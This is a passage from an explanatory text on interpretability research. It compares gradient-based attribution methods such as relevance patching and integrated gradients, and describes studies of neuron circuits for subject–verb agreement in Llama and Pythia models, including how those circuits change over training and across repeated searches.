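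With enough steps, the result for one activation is exact, but moving each activation separately would take even more runs than ablation. Researchers can save computation by moving many activations together, but a unit's score then also depends on how the others change along the path.

Arora and colleagues point out that several different calculations have nearly the same name. Some of them change the prompt's embeddings in steps, which changes the unit's activation. Suppose the activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 4 during the second, and the derivatives after those steps are 1 and 3. Conductance multiplies each derivative by the change in activation during that step and adds the products, which gives 1 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 12. IG-inputs multiplies the average derivative by the total change in activation, which gives 2 × 4 = 8. Arora and colleagues consider conductance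 better founded, but recent benchmarks don't use it.

### RelP

For their main result, Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. RelP computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the prompt. The copy treats the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the sigmoid factor inside each gated neuron's Swish function as constants. A neuron's score is its change in activation times the derivative in this copy.

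A gated neuron multiplies two inputs, so ordinary derivatives would count its output twice. With a gate input of 4 and another input of 3, the activation is 11.8. If the sigmoid factor stays fixed at 0.98, multiplying each input by its derivative also gives 11.8, for a total of 23.6. RelP halves both derivatives, so each input contributes 5.9 and the total equals the activation.

Treating so many quantities as constant makes the scores less noisy but hides some effects. The scores leave out a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. An entropy neuron, which works by changing the final divisor, would score close to zero even if it strongly affected the model's confidence. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to choose neurons, then tested those neurons by ablating them in the original model.

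### Two hundred neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues mainly used a subject–verb agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". The benchmark also has simple sentences ("The parents are") and two kinds with relative clauses. Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number. For each of the four kinds, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs and tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 other pairs. Their target was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

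They measured how well a set of neurons, or circuit, preserves the behaviour when they replace all other neurons' activations with averages. Let $m$ be the average logit difference:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit kept}) - m(\text{no neurons kept})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no neurons kept})}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 1 with all neurons ablated, and 3.7 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.9. A second test ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. If the circuit is complete, the same fraction should fall to zero. A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second when other neurons can do the same job.

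With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests. That count includes some neurons more than once, at different tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token. Circuits found with integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, had to be larger. RelP's neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers had expected to be much smaller. Two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, also had compact neuron circuits.

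These 200 neurons don't do the whole task. The test ablated only neurons, so all the attention heads could still carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence. The ablated neurons were held at their average activations, which can supply whatever is the same in every sentence, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Faithfulness is an average, so a circuit could score 1 by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

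RelP's advantage seems limited to small units. On a separate benchmark that traces connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, RelP and a simple form of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08. This fits Kramár and colleagues' view that the choice of gradient method depends on the size of the units.

### Why activations gave smaller circuits than outputs

Earlier comparisons usually measured an MLP block's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, and treated each coordinate of that vector as a "neuron". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, before the output matrix. With integrated gradients, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

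They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, but not on the coordinates of the output. For example, if one neuron carries the subject's number and its output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a circuit of activations needs only that neuron, but a circuit of output coordinates needs all four coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, an output vector has 4,096 coordinates.

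The scores support this explanation. Scores for activations varied more than scores for output coordinates and had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total. The highest-scoring activations also came from many layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Some of the highest-scoring neurons also combined quite different things. At the last token before the verb, the neuron with the highest score on sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" was strongly positive for the English word "it" and strongly negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Many of the examples were singular, but not all fit one simple description.

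A gradient score can nevertheless sometimes find a single neuron with a clear effect. In a second study, Arora and colleagues put 50 questions to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, each asking for the capital of the state containing a given city. They took one high-scoring neuron whose description mentioned state capitals and multiplied its activation by values between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL on which changing one neuron changed the answer as expected. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and interventions differ.

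### Choices that change a neuron's score

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to study how agreement develops during training. It follows one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". By step 2,000 of 143,000, the models were close to their peak accuracy at choosing the right verb form.

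Yao and colleagues then counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to produce at least half of the effect in two tests. In one, they replaced the neurons' activations with averages. In the other, they replaced them with activations from the partner sentence and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. In Pythia-1B, the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and was 31 at the end of training. The counts are approximate, because they tested only set sizes that were powers of two and estimated the values in between. Still, the fall is so large that the circuit's size must depend on how long the model has trained as well as on the task.

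They also checked whether their results depended on how they calculated the score. They had multiplied each neuron's activation by its derivative, which uses zero as the baseline. The alternative is to multiply the derivative by the difference in activation between the two sentences of a pair.

A neuron's score on one sentence can be very different with a zero baseline than with a baseline taken from the sentence with the opposite number. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when the subject is singular and 4.8 when it is plural, and its derivative for "is" minus "are" is 1. On the singular sentence, the neuron scores 5 with the zero baseline and 0.2 with the plural sentence as the baseline. On the plural sentence, the correct form is "are", so the subtraction is reversed and the derivative becomes −1. The neuron then scores −4.8 with the zero baseline and 0.2 with the singular sentence as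 the baseline. Averaged over both sentences, the score is 0.1 with the zero baseline and 0.2 with the opposite sentence as the baseline.

The zero-baseline score is therefore half the other score for every neuron, provided there are equal numbers of singular and plural subjects and the derivatives are equal and opposite. Yao and colleagues balanced singular and plural subjects, which probably explains why the two baselines ranked the top 50 neurons in the same order. If all the subjects had been singular, the zero baseline would have given high scores to neurons that are always active.

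Yao and colleagues' decision to block the gradient through all other MLPs made more difference. It meant that a neuron's score included only effects that travelled through the residual stream and attention heads, which undervalues neurons that work through later MLPs. Letting the gradient through includes those effects, but it can also count the same influence more than once.

| Change to the scoring method | Neurons in common, top 50 | Neurons in common, top 1,024 |
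|---|---|---|
| Partner sentence as the baseline | 50 | 944 |
| Gradient allowed through other MLPs | 42 | 356 |
| Integrated gradients with eight steps | 44 | – |

The three methods mostly agree on the top 50 neurons, but their lists of 1,024 share only about a third of their neurons when the gradient can pass through other MLPs, so a rank of 800 means little. The finding that circuits shrink during training didn't depend on the choice of method. The top 16 neurons accounted for 11–18% of what the top 1,024 added to the effect of the attention heads at step 2,000, and 52–66% at the end of training.

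### From many neurons to one direction in a head

Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing these units' activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, and swapping in their activations from the partner sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to the other form. Doing the same to the head and all the MLP layers they considered gave 83% and 88%. They chose the final neurons partly by hand and left out the first MLP layer because ablating it damaged the model's predictions in general.

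The head can write in 256 dimensions, but nearly all of its effect on agreement came from one direction. Swapping only that direction moved the preference by 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head, and swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. On this task, one number per attending token therefore captures what the head contributes. Yao and colleagues found the direction by training a search on agreement sentences, so the same number may not describe the head on other text.

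The head's score also doesn't show where the head got its information. When Yao and colleagues intervened separately on each token the head attended to, the subject had about twice as much effect as the preposition after it. The preposition is the same in both sentences of a pair, so earlier layers must have copied the subject's number there, just as "about" carried information from "report" in the earlier example.

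### Stability across inputs and repeated runs

The 18-neuron circuit also worked on other sentences. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, replacing its activations with their averages removed 73% of the preference, and swapping its activations moved the preference by 82%. The circuit also worked with most new subjects and verbs, but it failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. Roughly half of its neurons act at the last token before the verb, and Yao and colleagues had chosen them using sentences where that token was always a noun.

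Rankings were fairly stable over training as well. Of the 21 neurons that Pythia-1B needed at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end. The most important attention head was less stable, and changed in Pythia-1B and six of the ten smaller models. In one of those ten, the loss rose suddenly late in training, and the new set included none of the previous 12 neurons. The model could still do agreement, so it was now using different neurons for it.

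This makes it risky to conclude from two different lists that a model works in two different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same inference with circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. They varied how common the words in the prompts were and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits for their copying task across five Pythia models. Errors in gradients can't explain their results, because they used ACDC, which tests connections by patching and removes those that matter least.

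The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, and so did circuits from repeated searches on equally common words. Yet connections found in only one group's circuit also helped with the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many equivalent circuits, and they recommend repeating it and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

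They also found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of any selected head or MLP, including connections that were not selected in the search. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Gradient scores may vary even more across inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues that found high variance in these scores. Bayat Makou's team didn't look inside MLP blocks in their own experiments, so their results don't show whether two different lists of neurons would be as interchangeable as two lists of connections. Testing that would require ablating the neurons in each list on the inputs that produced the other list.
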